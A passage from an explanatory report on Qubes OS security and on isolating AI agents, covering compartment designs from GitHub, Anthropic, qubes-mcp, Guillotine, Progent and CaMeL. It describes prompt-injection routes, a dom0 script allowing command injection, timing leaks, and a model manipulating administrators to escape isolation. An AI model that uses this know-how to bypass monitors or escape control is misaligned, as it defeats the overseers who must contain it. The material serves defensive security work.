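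Checking every step would require a monitor that can see inside the qube. If the monitor were an ordinary program there, an agent with root access could switch it off, so it would fail Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamperproof. Removing passwordless root would make this harder, but the monitor would still depend on the qube's Linux kernel, which is far larger than the code Qubes tries to keep in its trusted core.

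A designer can instead turn an important step into a crossing by moving what the step needs into another qube. For example, a user can keep the keys for signing and decrypting email in a separate qube, `work-gpg`. A program in `work` then has to make a qrexec call to use a key, and the policy can allow the call and notify the user each time. The program can't copy the key, but it can still request a signature on a message that the user never meant to send.

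## How well has the small privileged layer protected Qubes?

A flaw in a browser or Wi-Fi driver on Qubes should expose one qube, not the whole computer, and the project's public record is consistent with that. The record also includes regular reports of flaws in Xen, processors and dom0 that could have let a hostile qube take over the computer or read other qubes' secrets. The project published more security bulletins in 2026 than in any earlier year.

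### Bulletins and advisories

Qubes OS lists its bulletins by date, which gives these totals up to 2025:

| Period | Bulletins | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2014 | 12 | 3 |
| 2015–2017 | 24 | 8 |
| 2018–2024 | 70 | 10 |
| 2025 | 3 | 3 |
| 2026, to late November | 16 | – |

The 2026 figure assumes that the project skipped no bulletin numbers. The project had reached bulletin 125 by late November, according to an automatically written summary in Intruder's *CVE-2026-119783*. The previous record was 13 bulletins, in 2022.

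*Qubes OS Security in the Public Record* (De Gregorio, 2026) analysed the 109 bulletins up to August 2025. The rate of new bulletins rose sharply around the start of 2015 and showed no significant trend after 2018. The 2026 total doesn't fit that pattern, but it doesn't prove that Qubes became less secure. Some of the flaws fixed that year were about ten years old, and researchers now use AI models to look for flaws.

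Many bulletins pass on advisories from the Xen Project, which develops the hypervisor. By March 2017, 17 of the 203 Xen advisories (8%) had affected Qubes, according to Qubes OS's *Xen Security Advisory (XSA) Tracker* (2017). De Gregorio counted 113 of 464 (24%) by late January 2026. If the criteria for counting an advisory stayed the same, 96 of the 261 published between those dates (37%) affected Qubes.

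The titles of bulletins from March to July 2026 name eight more such advisories, and two others followed in November, so the total is at least 123. This excludes flaws that only let an attacker crash or freeze the computer, because Qubes OS's *Xen security advisory (XSA) tracker* does not count those as affecting security.

Qubes avoids many Xen flaws because it does not use the features that contain them. Four of the Xen advisories published on 28 July 2026 affected Qubes, but others published that day did not. Qubes OS's *XSAs released on 2026-07-28* (2026) explains that Qubes does not use two of the features involved in those others and has not enabled a third. A hostile qube therefore could not reach the flaws in these features.

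De Gregorio also sorted the bulletins by origin, using keywords in their titles. A check of 30 bulletins against their full text found only one wrong label. Of the 109 bulletins, 87 came from Xen, processors and other outside components, and 22 from the project's own code. The Qubes code is much smaller than Xen and may well have produced more bulletins per line, so these shares do not show that the Qubes developers write safer code than the Xen developers.

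### Memory handling in Xen

Two Xen flaws disclosed in November 2026 let a malicious virtual machine read and write the memory of others, including dom0, and so take over the whole computer, according to The Hacker News' *Xen Hypervisor Flaws Let One Malicious VM Read and Write Any Other* (2026).

The flaws were in a mechanism that lets one virtual machine give another permission to copy parts of its memory. Duggan (2026) explains in *A Xen Flaw Found by Anthropic's Claude Lets One Guest VM Read* that Xen speeds up large batches of copies by reusing data it has already checked, but in some cases it failed to repeat the check when it should have. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder had warned designers about reusing the results of earlier checks.

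Every version of Xen since 4.6, released in 2015, had the flaws. Qubes received a corrected version, and Duggan found no report of anyone exploiting the flaws. *Qubes Security Bulletin 116* (2026) had covered another flaw in the same memory-sharing code three months earlier.

Later in November, the Xen Project disclosed a flaw in how Xen takes memory back from a virtual machine. The processor keeps a temporary record of which memory each machine may use. Xen could free a page of memory before clearing this record, then give the page to another machine while the first machine still had access to it. Intruder lists leaked information and greater privileges for the attacker among the possible consequences. *Qubes Security Bulletin 110* (2026) describes a related fault from March, in which Xen went on using freed memory that had held its address tables.

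Qubes can switch off an optional feature, but it cannot run without sharing and reassigning memory. Even a smaller hypervisor would need code to do this, and an error of a few lines in that code can defeat the isolation between all the qubes.

### Side channels in the processor

A side channel reveals information through a physical effect of a computation, such as the time it takes. Modern processors predict which instructions a program will need next and start running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results but can leave traces in its caches and other internal storage. A program in another qube may be able to work out secret data from those traces, even though Xen never gave it access to the memory that held the data.

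*Qubes Security Bulletin 112* (2026) concerns a leak of this general type in the part of the processor that divides floating-point numbers. De Gregorio found that 23 of the 109 bulletins up to August 2025 concerned such leaks or related updates to microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor. All 23 date from 2018 or later, and they make up almost a third of the bulletins from that period.

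Shrinking dom0 does nothing about these leaks. Xen can contain some of them by clearing the processor's internal storage when it switches between virtual machines, and manufacturers can issue new microcode, but both measures work only after someone has found the leak. Keeping secrets on a separate computer avoids sharing a processor.

### Code in dom0

Dom0 can be vulnerable even when the user sends data out of it. *Qubes Security Bulletin 118* (2026) describes a flaw in the tool for copying files from dom0 to another qube. The receiving qube sends back a confirmation, and dom0 may include part of it in an error message. Dom0 handled that text unsafely, so a compromised qube could run a command in dom0 and take control of the computer.

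The attack worked only if the user copied a file from dom0 to the compromised qube. All releases of Qubes had the flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-82636* (2026), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, gives the flaw's severity as 7.9 out of 10.

The files travelled in the recommended direction, from a more trusted qube to a less trusted one, but the less trusted qube sent a confirmation back. The developers had already written a copying tool for ordinary qubes that did the same job without the unsafe step.

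Other bulletins involve parts of dom0 that are not on the project's list of security-critical code. For example, a bulletin from April 2026 describes a way to bypass the desktop screensaver's login screen. Someone at the keyboard can reach the screensaver, even if a hostile qube cannot. The project's estimate of its trusted code is therefore too low when the attacker has physical access.

Organisations that build on Qubes can add weaknesses of their own. SecureDrop Workstation, a system for handling documents from anonymous sources, uses Qubes to isolate USB devices. SecureDrop's *Advisory* of November 2026 describes a flaw in its code for attaching those devices automatically, which could have let a compromised qube attach any device. SecureDrop knew of no attacks that used the flaw.

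### Would a smaller kernel have prevented the flaws?

The Qubes record cannot show how many serious flaws the same users would have faced on an ordinary operating system. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) addressed a similar question for Linux by comparing it with a system built on a microkernel, a kernel that manages memory, processor time and communication between programs but leaves drivers, file systems and networking to separate programs.

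"The Jury Is In: Monolithic OS Design Is Flawed" examines 115 Linux flaws that a public database rated as critical. For each one, it assesses what an attacker could have achieved if the faulty code had run as a separate component of a hypothetical microkernel system, modeled on seL4, a microkernel with a mathematical proof of correctness.

By one estimate, the microkernel design alone would have eliminated 29% of the flaws, and a verified kernel would have raised that to 40%. Most of the others would have become less serious because the attacker would have controlled only one component, but about 4% would have remained critical.

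These figures support keeping drivers and services out of the privileged core, but nobody built the hypothetical system and attacked it. The researchers made the judgements themselves, and Heiser was a leader of the seL4 project. They started from known flaws in Linux, so they could not count new flaws that a divided system would introduce in the connections between its parts.

Several of the flaws in the Qubes bulletins concern qrexec, the clipboard or file copying between qubes, which an undivided system would not need in the same form. They are far fewer than the flaws from Xen and processors, but a full comparison would have to count them against the benefit of dividing the system.

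Qubes isolates its network and USB drivers much as the system in the study would, but Xen is much larger than seL4 and has no comparable proof. The 40% figure therefore doesn't apply to Qubes, but much of the reasoning about isolated drivers does.

### What the seL4 proof covers

In *seL4*, Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that a kernel's C code can do only what their precise specification of the kernel allows. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, and a computer program checked every step of the proof. The result rules out whole classes of error in the C code, such as writing past the end of a memory buffer.

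Verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years, including the development of tools and methods, and produced some 200,000 lines of proof. Designing and writing the kernel had taken about two person-years. Earlier testing and use had found 16 defects in the C code, and the verification found another 144. Together that is roughly 18 defects per thousand lines, well above Wagner's industry rate, although the comparison is unfair to seL4 because later testing would normally catch many of these errors. The kernel had these defects despite its small size, but its size made the proof feasible.

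The original proof covered a single-core version of the kernel and assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware worked correctly. Researchers later extended it to the compiled program for some processors, which removed the need to trust the compiler. They also proved that the kernel enforces limits on which components can change or read one another's data.

The limits seL4 enforces depend on its configuration. If an administrator gives a component access to the wrong file, a correct kernel will allow the access. The proofs also don't rule out timing leaks, so a processor side channel can still leak data across a boundary that seL4 otherwise enforces correctly.

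A desktop also needs drivers, a display, storage and a way to install updates. Someone could build these as separate components on seL4, but the kernel's proof would not cover them. The proof makes total failure through the kernel much less likely, but the designer still has to decide how much power to give each of the other components.

### Breaking up dom0

Researchers have also tried to reduce the amount of code with dom0's power while keeping Xen. In *Improving Xen Security through Disaggregation*, Murray, Milos and Hand (2008) moved the program that creates new virtual machines into a small virtual machine of its own. This program needs unusually wide access because it has to load an operating system into each new machine's memory. After the move, the ordinary programs in dom0 no longer needed that access.

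Colp and colleagues (2011) went further in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, which describes a system called Xoar. They divided the work of dom0 among nine kinds of component and gave each only the privileges it needed. Some components existed only while the computer was starting, and Xoar could regularly restart others from a clean state, so an attacker who took one over might soon lose control of it.

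Xoar reduced the code that held dom0's broadest powers from more than seven million lines of Linux to about 13,000 lines. Neither figure includes Xen, which had about 280,000 lines. Colp and colleagues found that 21 of 23 known flaws that a hostile virtual machine could exploit were in the control domain's services, and the other two were in the hypervisor. Dividing those services would have limited the damage from most of the flaws in them.

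In the Qubes bulletins, by contrast, most flaws come from outside the project's own code, many of them from Xen. One reason may be that Qubes already runs several risky services outside dom0. Xen would make up about 95% of the remaining privileged code in a system like Xoar, so splitting dom0 into smaller pieces would do little against flaws like those of November 2026. Splitting dom0 would help more against a flaw like the one in the file-copying tool, if the part that handled the confirmation had no power over other qubes.

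### Buggy code and backdoored code

The Qubes OS project distinguishes buggy code, which has accidental flaws, from backdoored code, which someone has deliberately written to work against the user. Isolation defends well against a bug in a program that holds nothing valuable, but poorly against a backdoor in the program that handles the data the user wants to protect.

If the email program in a work qube has a backdoor, it can send copies of the user's messages to an attacker without exploiting Xen or dom0, because it needs access to both the messages and the network to work. The project acknowledges that even a perfect trusted core would be of little use if all the software inside the qubes had backdoors. Only qubes without network access would then remain "somewhat trustworthy".

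Users therefore have to trust the suppliers of the programs in their most sensitive qubes, though not the suppliers of everything else. For example, a backdoored email program can read the user's work email, which a backdoored game in a disposable qube can't reach. An AI agent that acts against its user's interests is more like the email program, because it can do harm with files and connections the user deliberately gave it.

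### Fewer total failures, but no immunity

There is good evidence that the design reduces the number of flaws that can expose the whole computer. Attackers regularly find flaws in browsers, document viewers and drivers. On Qubes, they need another flaw to escape the qube, and the bulletins show that such flaws do occur but are much less common than flaws in ordinary software.

De Gregorio stresses that the bulletins measure what the project has published, which depends on how hard researchers look for flaws and how they report them. The bulletins don't show how often attackers have succeeded. There were only three in 2025, but that may be only because nobody found the older flaws until 2026.

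Fixes also take time to reach users. In five bulletins from 2019 to 2025 that De Gregorio examined, the fixes were available for testing on the day of publication, and the project expected to move them to the stable version about two weeks later. Users who wait for the stable version may therefore run software with a publicly known flaw during that time.

How much an attacker gains by compromising one qube depends on what the user keeps in it. Someone who stores bank details and work files in the qube they use for casual browsing can lose both to a single browser flaw, even if Xen, dom0 and the processor work perfectly.

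## What does the Qubes layout look like around an AI agent?

An AI agent takes the place of an app qube and runs in a compartment with few privileges. Its network traffic leaves through a separate exit, its passwords and keys stay in other compartments, and a mediator gives it access to a few named services. GitHub and Anthropic described systems of this kind in 2026, and a community project has built one on Qubes.

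GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a layout close to that of Qubes. GitHub Agentic Workflows lets AI agents maintain code repositories unsupervised, for example by writing tests. The agent runs in a container, a compartment with its own view of the files and network. Containers on one machine share an operating-system kernel, unlike virtual machines, which each have their own. The agent uses outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools.

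| Job | Qubes | GitHub Agentic Workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the untrusted program | App qube | Agent container |
| Control network traffic | sys-firewall and sys-net | Firewall with a list of permitted domains |
| Keep credentials away from the program | A separate qube, such as `work-gpg` | API proxy for the model's credentials, MCP gateway for the tools' |
| Offer named services | qrexec, with its policy in dom0 | MCP gateway for reading, SafeOutputs for changes |
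| Keep the parts separate | Xen | Linux kernel and container software, inside one virtual machine |

An agent that fixes a reported bug would use these parts as follows:

1. The agent reads the bug report through the gateway, which gives it read-only access to GitHub.
2. It consults a language model through the API proxy, which adds the necessary credentials to the request.
3. It downloads a software library, if the firewall's list includes the library's website.
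4. It submits a code change, which SafeOutputs stores instead of sending to the repository.
5. When the agent has finished, ordinary code checks the stored changes against rules that the workflow's author has set. A second AI agent looks for leaked secrets and malicious code, and can block the changes.
6. A separate job, which has permission to write, makes the changes that remain.

The rules in step 5 can limit the kind and number of changes. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may open at most three pull requests (proposed code changes) in one run.

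The agent can use the model's credentials but can't copy them, just as a program in a work qube can use a key in `work-gpg`. But the proxy doesn't check which program is calling, so malware in the agent's container could also send requests to the model.

Unlike qrexec, GitHub's filters read everything the agent wants to publish. This lets them enforce finer rules, but it also exposes their flaws to the agent. They also work only for changes that can wait until the agent finishes, and an agent that needs a customer's reply before its next step can't hold all its messages that long.

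GitHub relies on more code than Qubes does to keep the parts separate. The agent shares a Linux kernel with the firewall, the proxy and the gateway, so it could exploit a flaw in that kernel to get the credentials they hold. On Qubes, exploiting a flaw in its qube's kernel would give the agent control of that qube only.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that code written by the company's model, Claude, used to run in the same container as credentials. To get them, an attacker only had to persuade Claude to read its own settings. Anthropic moved the credentials for outside tools to a vault, because leaving even narrowly limited ones in the container would have meant guessing what an increasingly capable model could do with them. A proxy now fetches the credentials when Claude calls a tool, and neither Claude nor the program that runs it receives them.

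### qubes-mcp, an agent that manages qubes

An agent on Qubes can work in its own app qube. *Autonomous AI agents inside a Qubes-isolated sandbox* (Schose, 2026) describes qubes-mcp, a community project that gives the agent a larger role. By sending requests to an MCP server in a qube named `mcp-control`, the agent can create and delete qubes, run commands in them as root, and move files between them.

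The agent may manage only qubes with the tag `ai-managed`. If a malicious web page causes the agent to try to start `vault`, the qube that holds the user's encryption keys, a script in dom0 finds that `vault` lacks the tag and blocks the request. The agent can't add the tag first, because the qrexec policy blocks every call it makes to change tags. Only the user, working in dom0, and the scripts that create qubes for the agent can apply the tag.

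When the agent changes certain settings, such as a qube's template or network connection, the scripts also check the new value, which ordinary qrexec rules can't do.

Untagged qubes are hidden from the agent. If it requests information about `vault`, it gets "not found", as it would for a qube that doesn't exist. An attacker therefore can't learn from the answers that the user has a qube named after a particular bank or client. The response time might still reveal this. Marczykowski-Górecki, the lead Qubes developer, noted in a reply to Schose (2026) in *qubes-mcp design review* that checking only whether a qube exists takes less time than also checking its tag. He doubted that anyone could easily remove the difference, but did not know whether an attacker could measure it in practice.

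All the agent's qubes reach the internet through a single qube, `ai-net-router`. From dom0, the user connects this router to the ordinary firewall, a VPN, the anonymity network Tor or nothing, and the agent can't change that choice. The choice of connection doesn't limit which sites the agent can reach. Schose didn't install a list of permitted sites on the router because the agent can still change the firewall rules there. Unless the user keeps the router offline, an agent under prompt injection could upload its files to any website.

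For a risky task, the agent can request a disposable qube, which runs the task and then disappears. The dom0 script tags the new qube before sending the qube's name to the agent. Schose believes this gives other programs no chance to exploit the qube while it is untagged, but asked other developers to confirm it.

The agent's qubes are less protected from one another than ordinary qubes are. Files can pass between them without a prompt, and Marczykowski-Górecki asked whether Schose had meant to allow every such copy. The agent also has root access in all of them, so anyone who controls the agent controls the whole group. Keeping the qubes separate still helps against a malicious package that the agent installs in one of them, but the important boundary is between the tagged qubes and the rest of the system.

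### What qubes-mcp adds to dom0

The qubes-mcp project had added nine services to dom0 by 25 May 2026 and eleven by 31 May. Each is a script that runs with dom0's authority and takes requests from an untrusted qube. The Qubes project's list of security-critical code has eleven components in dom0, so qubes-mcp doubles that number, although its scripts are much smaller than components such as Xenstore.

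These scripts are in the same position as the compiler in Hardy's account of the confused deputy. They can change any qube on the computer, so they must check that the agent is entitled to make each request. A single missing check could give the agent power over `vault`.

Another proposal from the Qubes forum shows how easily such a script can go wrong. *A Reasonably Secure Agentic System* puts an agent in its own qube and gives it a dom0 script of about 20 lines, which accepts three actions: opening a link, running a web search and installing a program. The script pastes the link or program name into a shell command without checking it. An agent could add its own command after the program name, and the target qube would run it as root, although the post claims that a destructive command would fail because it is not on the list. The user has to approve each installation first, but the prompt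 can't show the program name or the added command, because the script receives them only after the approval.

Some of the qubes-mcp scripts may be unnecessary. Marczykowski-Górecki pointed out that the existing policy can already limit many calls by tag. This rule, for example, lets `mcp-control` start only the agent's qubes:

```
admin.vm.Start  *  mcp-control  @tag:ai-managed  allow target=dom0
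```

Qubes can also automatically add the `ai-managed` tag to every qube that `mcp-control` creates. Schose had written a script to start and delete qubes because a similar rule failed for disposable ones. Marczykowski-Górecki thought this failure might be a bug.

Adding code to the core can be worthwhile if it replaces something worse. *Introducing the Qubes Admin API* compares SSH, a program for controlling other computers, with its predecessor Telnet, which is simpler but much less secure. One user in the forum discussion of qubes-mcp had given an agent root access to a network qube with no mediator. Eleven small scripts could be an improvement for that user, but someone who would otherwise keep the agent in a single app qube would be adding risk to dom0 in exchange for convenience.

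Qubes-mcp is the work of one person, Schose, who describes it as an AI-assisted implementation of boundaries that a human designed. Schose reports testing most of the planned stages and has asked for outside review, but a developer's tests of their own system are weak evidence that it can resist an attacker. Marczykowski-Górecki called the idea interesting but advised great caution, because language models often make mistakes such as deleting important data. He accepted that keeping sensitive qubes out of the agent's reach is a fair answer, but expected people to want help with their real qubes, "not just empty mockups".

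### Anthropic's three layouts

Anthropic chose different compartments for different users. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, describes three products.

The chat service claude.ai runs Claude's code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Software named gVisor separates the container from the server's kernel. The agent can't reach the user's computer, so the main task is to protect Anthropic's systems and keep customers' data separate. This also means the agent can give little lasting help with the user's local files.

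Claude Code, a tool for programmers, runs on the user's computer. At first, users had to approve each command that could change something, but they soon paid less attention to the prompts. Anthropic then added a sandbox, which uses the operating system's controls to limit what a program can do. By default, code in the sandbox can read files, but it can write only in the project's folder and cannot use the network.

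Three of the flaws that outsiders reported in Claude Code involved code that ran before this protection applied. In one, Claude Code read a downloaded project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the folder, and an attacker could use those settings to run a command. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation covers start-up for this reason. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it reads the settings.

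Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine has its own Linux kernel and can access only the folders the user shares with it. Credentials stay in the host computer's password store. Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's kernel and would still work if the agent became root inside the virtual machine.

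### Why the agent moved out of the virtual machine

The first version of Cowork ran everything inside the virtual machine, including the agent loop, the program that sends text to the model and carries out the actions in its replies. No component outside the virtual machine could exempt the agent from its restrictions. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox determines for each command whether the restrictions apply, so a persuasive injected prompt or a careless click can let a command run without them.

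Anthropic wanted a fixed boundary because Cowork's typical user can't judge a shell command. Asking them to approve exceptions would add little security. A boundary without exceptions is also simpler to analyse, since an attacker can't persuade anyone to grant one.

The design proved fragile because the agent couldn't start if the virtual machine failed to start, which left the program unusable. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host computer so that Claude could still answer the user and help find the fault. Code that Claude writes still runs inside the virtual machine, and Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal.

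That is plausible for hostile code, but the change enlarges the TCB. The loop now runs on the host and reads text that an attacker may have influenced. A flaw in how it handles that text could expose the whole computer, rather than only the virtual machine as before.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the host. They had been hard to audit inside the virtual machine, and updates to the virtual machine could break them. Some could not run there because they had to work with other programs on the computer, such as databases. Anthropic treats these servers like any other user-installed software and leaves it to company administrators to decide which ones to allow.

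When the agent calls a local server, the server acts outside the virtual machine, with whatever powers it has. This is a larger departure from the Qubes layout, and confinement then depends on each server's code. GitHub keeps its MCP servers in separate containers, and a Qubes user could give each server its own qube.

Isolation had another drawback for companies. Many install security software that checks each computer for signs of attack, and this software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, which appeared as one opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

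GitHub records an agent's traffic at the firewall, the proxy and the gateway, rather than with security software inside the virtual machine, where an agent with root access might switch it off. These logs are harder for the agent to alter. They show what it sent and requested, but not everything it did between requests.

### Network cards, disks and graphics processors

Most hardware fits the Qubes layout well. According to Qubes OS's *How to use PCI devices*, the installer gives the network and USB controllers to sys-net and sys-usb by default. An agent's qube can use a virtual network connection and a virtual disk. Qubes OS's *Device handling security* adds that Xen must normally be able to reset a device completely before a qube may have it, so that one qube can't leave the device in a dangerous state for the next.

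The large language model is harder to place because it performs billions of calculations for each token, usually on a graphics processor (GPU). Rutkowska, replying to Sirenfal (2013) in *Clarifications on GPU security*, listed three ways to give qubes a GPU. Dom0 could accept high-level graphics commands from them, imitate a GPU for each qube, or hand the real one to a single qube.

The first two would require a program in dom0 to interpret complicated requests from untrusted qubes. Rutkowska expected this program to be orders of magnitude more complex than the equivalent for disks, and "an ideal target for attacks". Even a program without bugs might let one qube's commands read another qube's images.

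Users have made the third option work. *Step-by-step nvidia GPU passthrough for cuda/vulkan compute applications* (tunt, 2025) shows how to set up a qube named `sys-gpu` that controls an Nvidia card and runs AI models. A reply in the forum thread *How can i securly(albeit comparatively) use Claude , Claude code on QubesOs?* points out that a laptop with only one graphics processor has none to spare for the model, because the desktop needs it.

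If the agent runs in a different qube and exchanges only text with `sys-gpu`, the GPU driver is in much the same position as the Wi-Fi driver in `sys-net`. It is large and may have flaws, but it has no special power over the rest of the computer. However, `sys-gpu` has to read every prompt, whereas `sys-net` can carry encrypted traffic without reading it. An attacker who controlled `sys-gpu` could also write the model's replies and so choose the agent's actions, though the mediator would still limit what those actions could do.

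Sharing one GPU is riskier. In *My Paranoid Coding Machine Setup*, Long (2026) keeps coding agents in a virtual machine and sends their GPU jobs to a separate gVisor sandbox on the host. These jobs use the same GPU as the desktop and can reach the GPU driver in the host's kernel. A flaw in the driver could therefore let a malicious job escape its sandbox, even if the virtual machine has no flaws.

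Some newer devices have a feature called SR-IOV, which lets one device appear as several so that each virtual machine can have its own share. A message in the Qubes mailing-list thread *About iGPU hardware acceleration on Qubes OS; Intel GVT-g*, written before the relevant Intel chips went on sale, promised that Qubes would support SR-IOV once the standard Linux kernel did. SR-IOV would keep the complicated interpreter out of dom0, but Qubes would have to rely on the GPU to keep the shares separate.

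An agent can avoid the problem by using a model hosted by a provider. Its compartment then needs no GPU, only a connection to the provider, which will see everything the agent sends. The provider can also run the agent loop. VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials* describes a setup where Anthropic runs the loop and the tools run on the customer's systems. The customer's mediator can still check each request from the loop, but it doesn't control the computers that run the model, so the provider has to protect those itself.

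### Guillotine, a hypervisor for the model itself

Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025), in *Guillotine*, propose a hypervisor for those computers. They assume that the attacker is the model, which may study its surroundings to find a way out. Their paper presents only a design, which needs specially made processors.

Guillotine runs the model and the hypervisor on separate processor cores with separate memory. The model's cores have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory. They also share no caches with the hypervisor's cores, which removes many of the side channels that Xen has to contain in software. The hypervisor can pause the model's cores, inspect their memory or switch them off.

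The model can't operate any device directly, including a GPU. To use one, it must follow these steps:

1. The model writes a request in a small area of memory that it shares with the hypervisor, and sends a signal.
2. The hypervisor examines the request and, if it is reasonable, operates the device.
3. The hypervisor writes the result in the shared memory and signals back.

The model can use a device only if the hypervisor grants it a capability for that device. Mickens and colleagues rule out SR-IOV because it would let the model exchange data with a device unobserved. They chose complete mediation over speed but do not measure how much slower a model would run.

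The solution Mickens and colleagues propose raises Rutkowska's objection again, because the code the hypervisor needs to operate the GPU would be in the most trusted part of the system. They want a mathematical proof that the hypervisor is correct, as seL4 has, but that proof took years for a kernel much smaller than a GPU driver. The hypervisor could pass the model's commands to the GPU without interpreting them, but it would then have little basis for deciding which ones were reasonable.

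Guillotine also has six levels of isolation. At the first, the model can use all its permitted devices. The second restricts or records more of its activity, and the third cuts it off from every device but leaves its memory available for study. The fourth switches off the processors and disconnects the cables. The fifth destroys the cables, and the sixth destroys the whole installation, for example by fire or flooding.

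Seven administrators control these levels. Five must agree to loosen the isolation, but three can tighten it. A model that had manipulated four of them still could not free itself, and the other three could shut it down. If it manipulated five, it could get them to loosen the isolation. The hypervisor can tighten the isolation on its own but never loosen it.

The decision to tighten may come from a "misbehavior detector", which Mickens and colleagues include in the TCB but leave largely unspecified. Some of the methods they suggest look for dangerous patterns in the model's internal calculations, and others check its inputs and outputs. The processors and the hypervisor can enforce the detector's decision without a trained model, but the detector may well need one to make that decision.

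## How much of an agent's behaviour can fixed rules govern?

Fixed rules can control which tools an agent uses, which files it changes and which sites it contacts. If the mediator also tracks sensitive data, rules can control where that data goes. They can't determine whether a permitted action is the one the user wanted. They also work only if the agent can't bypass the check, which depends on where the designer puts it.

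### Tool calls, system calls and network traffic

A designer can check the agent's tool calls, its system calls or its network traffic. A system call is a program's request to the operating system's kernel, for example to open a file or connect to a server.

| Place of the check | What a rule can use | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The tool's name and arguments, such as the recipient of an email | What a script does once a tool has started it |
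| System call | The files, programs and connections that any running program uses | What the data means and why the program needs it |
| Network | The destination, and the content if a proxy can decrypt it | Changes to local files, and which file the data came from |

Useful rules are easiest to write for tool calls, because their arguments are explicit. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks tool calls on the grounds that all of an agent's external effects pass through them. That is true, but the tool may be a shell or a Python interpreter, which can run arbitrary code.

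Suppose an agent writes a script and then asks for `run("python3 report.py")`. The mediator checks that one call, but the script can then read fifty files and contact a server without another check. Examining the script first won't reliably reveal which files and servers it will use, because a program can build file names and addresses while it runs. Banning scripts would prevent this but make a coding agent far less useful.

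A check on tool calls therefore provides complete mediation only if the rest of the system prevents actions from bypassing it. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a firewall that adds only about 8 milliseconds to a typical tool call, but it doesn't cover calls made outside the modified client software. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) lists complete mediation among seven conditions that a real system must meet before the paper's theorems apply. An agent that runs an unmonitored browser doesn't meet all of them.

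At the kernel level, the mechanism itself can ensure complete mediation, because a program needs the kernel to open a file or a connection, whatever language it uses and whoever wrote it. The monitor still has to check or block every kind of request, including those made through Linux interfaces that move data without the usual read and write calls.

The drawback of enforcing rules in the kernel is that the meaning of a request is no longer readable there. The kernel handles a $5,000 refund as encrypted data bound for a payment company's server, so a $100 limit needs a check that can read the amount. The Qubes and GitHub layouts can combine the two levels. If data can leave a compartment only through a few named services, a script has to use them too, and a rule on those services covers everything that leaves.

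### Progent: permissions for each task

Progent places a list of rules between an agent and its tools. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, subject to conditions on the arguments. In simplified form, a rule might be:

```
allow send_slack_msg when to == "alice"
```

Progent applies the forbid rules first, then the allow rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. This follows the principle of least privilege, but the privileges an agent needs differ between tasks, and few users would write a new policy for every request. A language model therefore writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. It then proposes changes as the agent learns more.

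Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to do the jobs listed in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules for reading email and posting to Slack. These give the agent new powers, so they need approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model limits the Slack rule to that name. This only removes powers, so Progent applies it at once.
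4. One of the recent messages contains a prompt injection. If it misleads the model into proposing a rule for sending email, that rule also needs approval.

Progent uses a solver, a program that settles questions about logical formulas, to decide which policy changes need approval. The solver checks whether the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. If so, the change takes effect automatically. Any other change needs approval, so the agent's powers can never grow without it, even if an attacker controls what the model proposes.

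Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two benchmarks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which has everyday tasks such as banking, travel and email, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. They report that the agent remained about as good at its tasks, and that only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval.

In these tests, however, the system approved every request for new powers, to imitate a careless user. The approval guarantee therefore stopped nothing, and the low attack rates depended on a language model writing good policies. The first policy alone reduced the attack rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Progent enforces its rules without a learned model, but a trained model writes most of them.

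### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that it divides the work between two models and an interpreter:

- The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short Python program for the whole task.
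- The quarantined model handles untrusted text, for example by summarising a document. It has no tools.
- The interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It records where each value came from and can check a policy before each tool call.

If a user asks the agent to email a colleague a summary of meeting notes, the program fetches the notes, passes them to the quarantined model and emails the result. An instruction hidden in the notes can distort the summary, but it can't add a second email, because the planning model never receives the notes. The interpreter's policy can also stop data from a private file going to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

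If the planning model wrote a program with more than one branch, untrusted data can still determine which one runs, but it can't create a new branch. So CaMeL can't carry out Alice's list of jobs unless the program already provides for them.

This inflexibility reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) reports that CaMeL completes 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with newer models on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models seem to be better at writing a program for data they haven't seen.

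*ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also much slower than defences that only filter or rephrase text, because it may have to write a program, correct it after errors and call the quarantined model several times.

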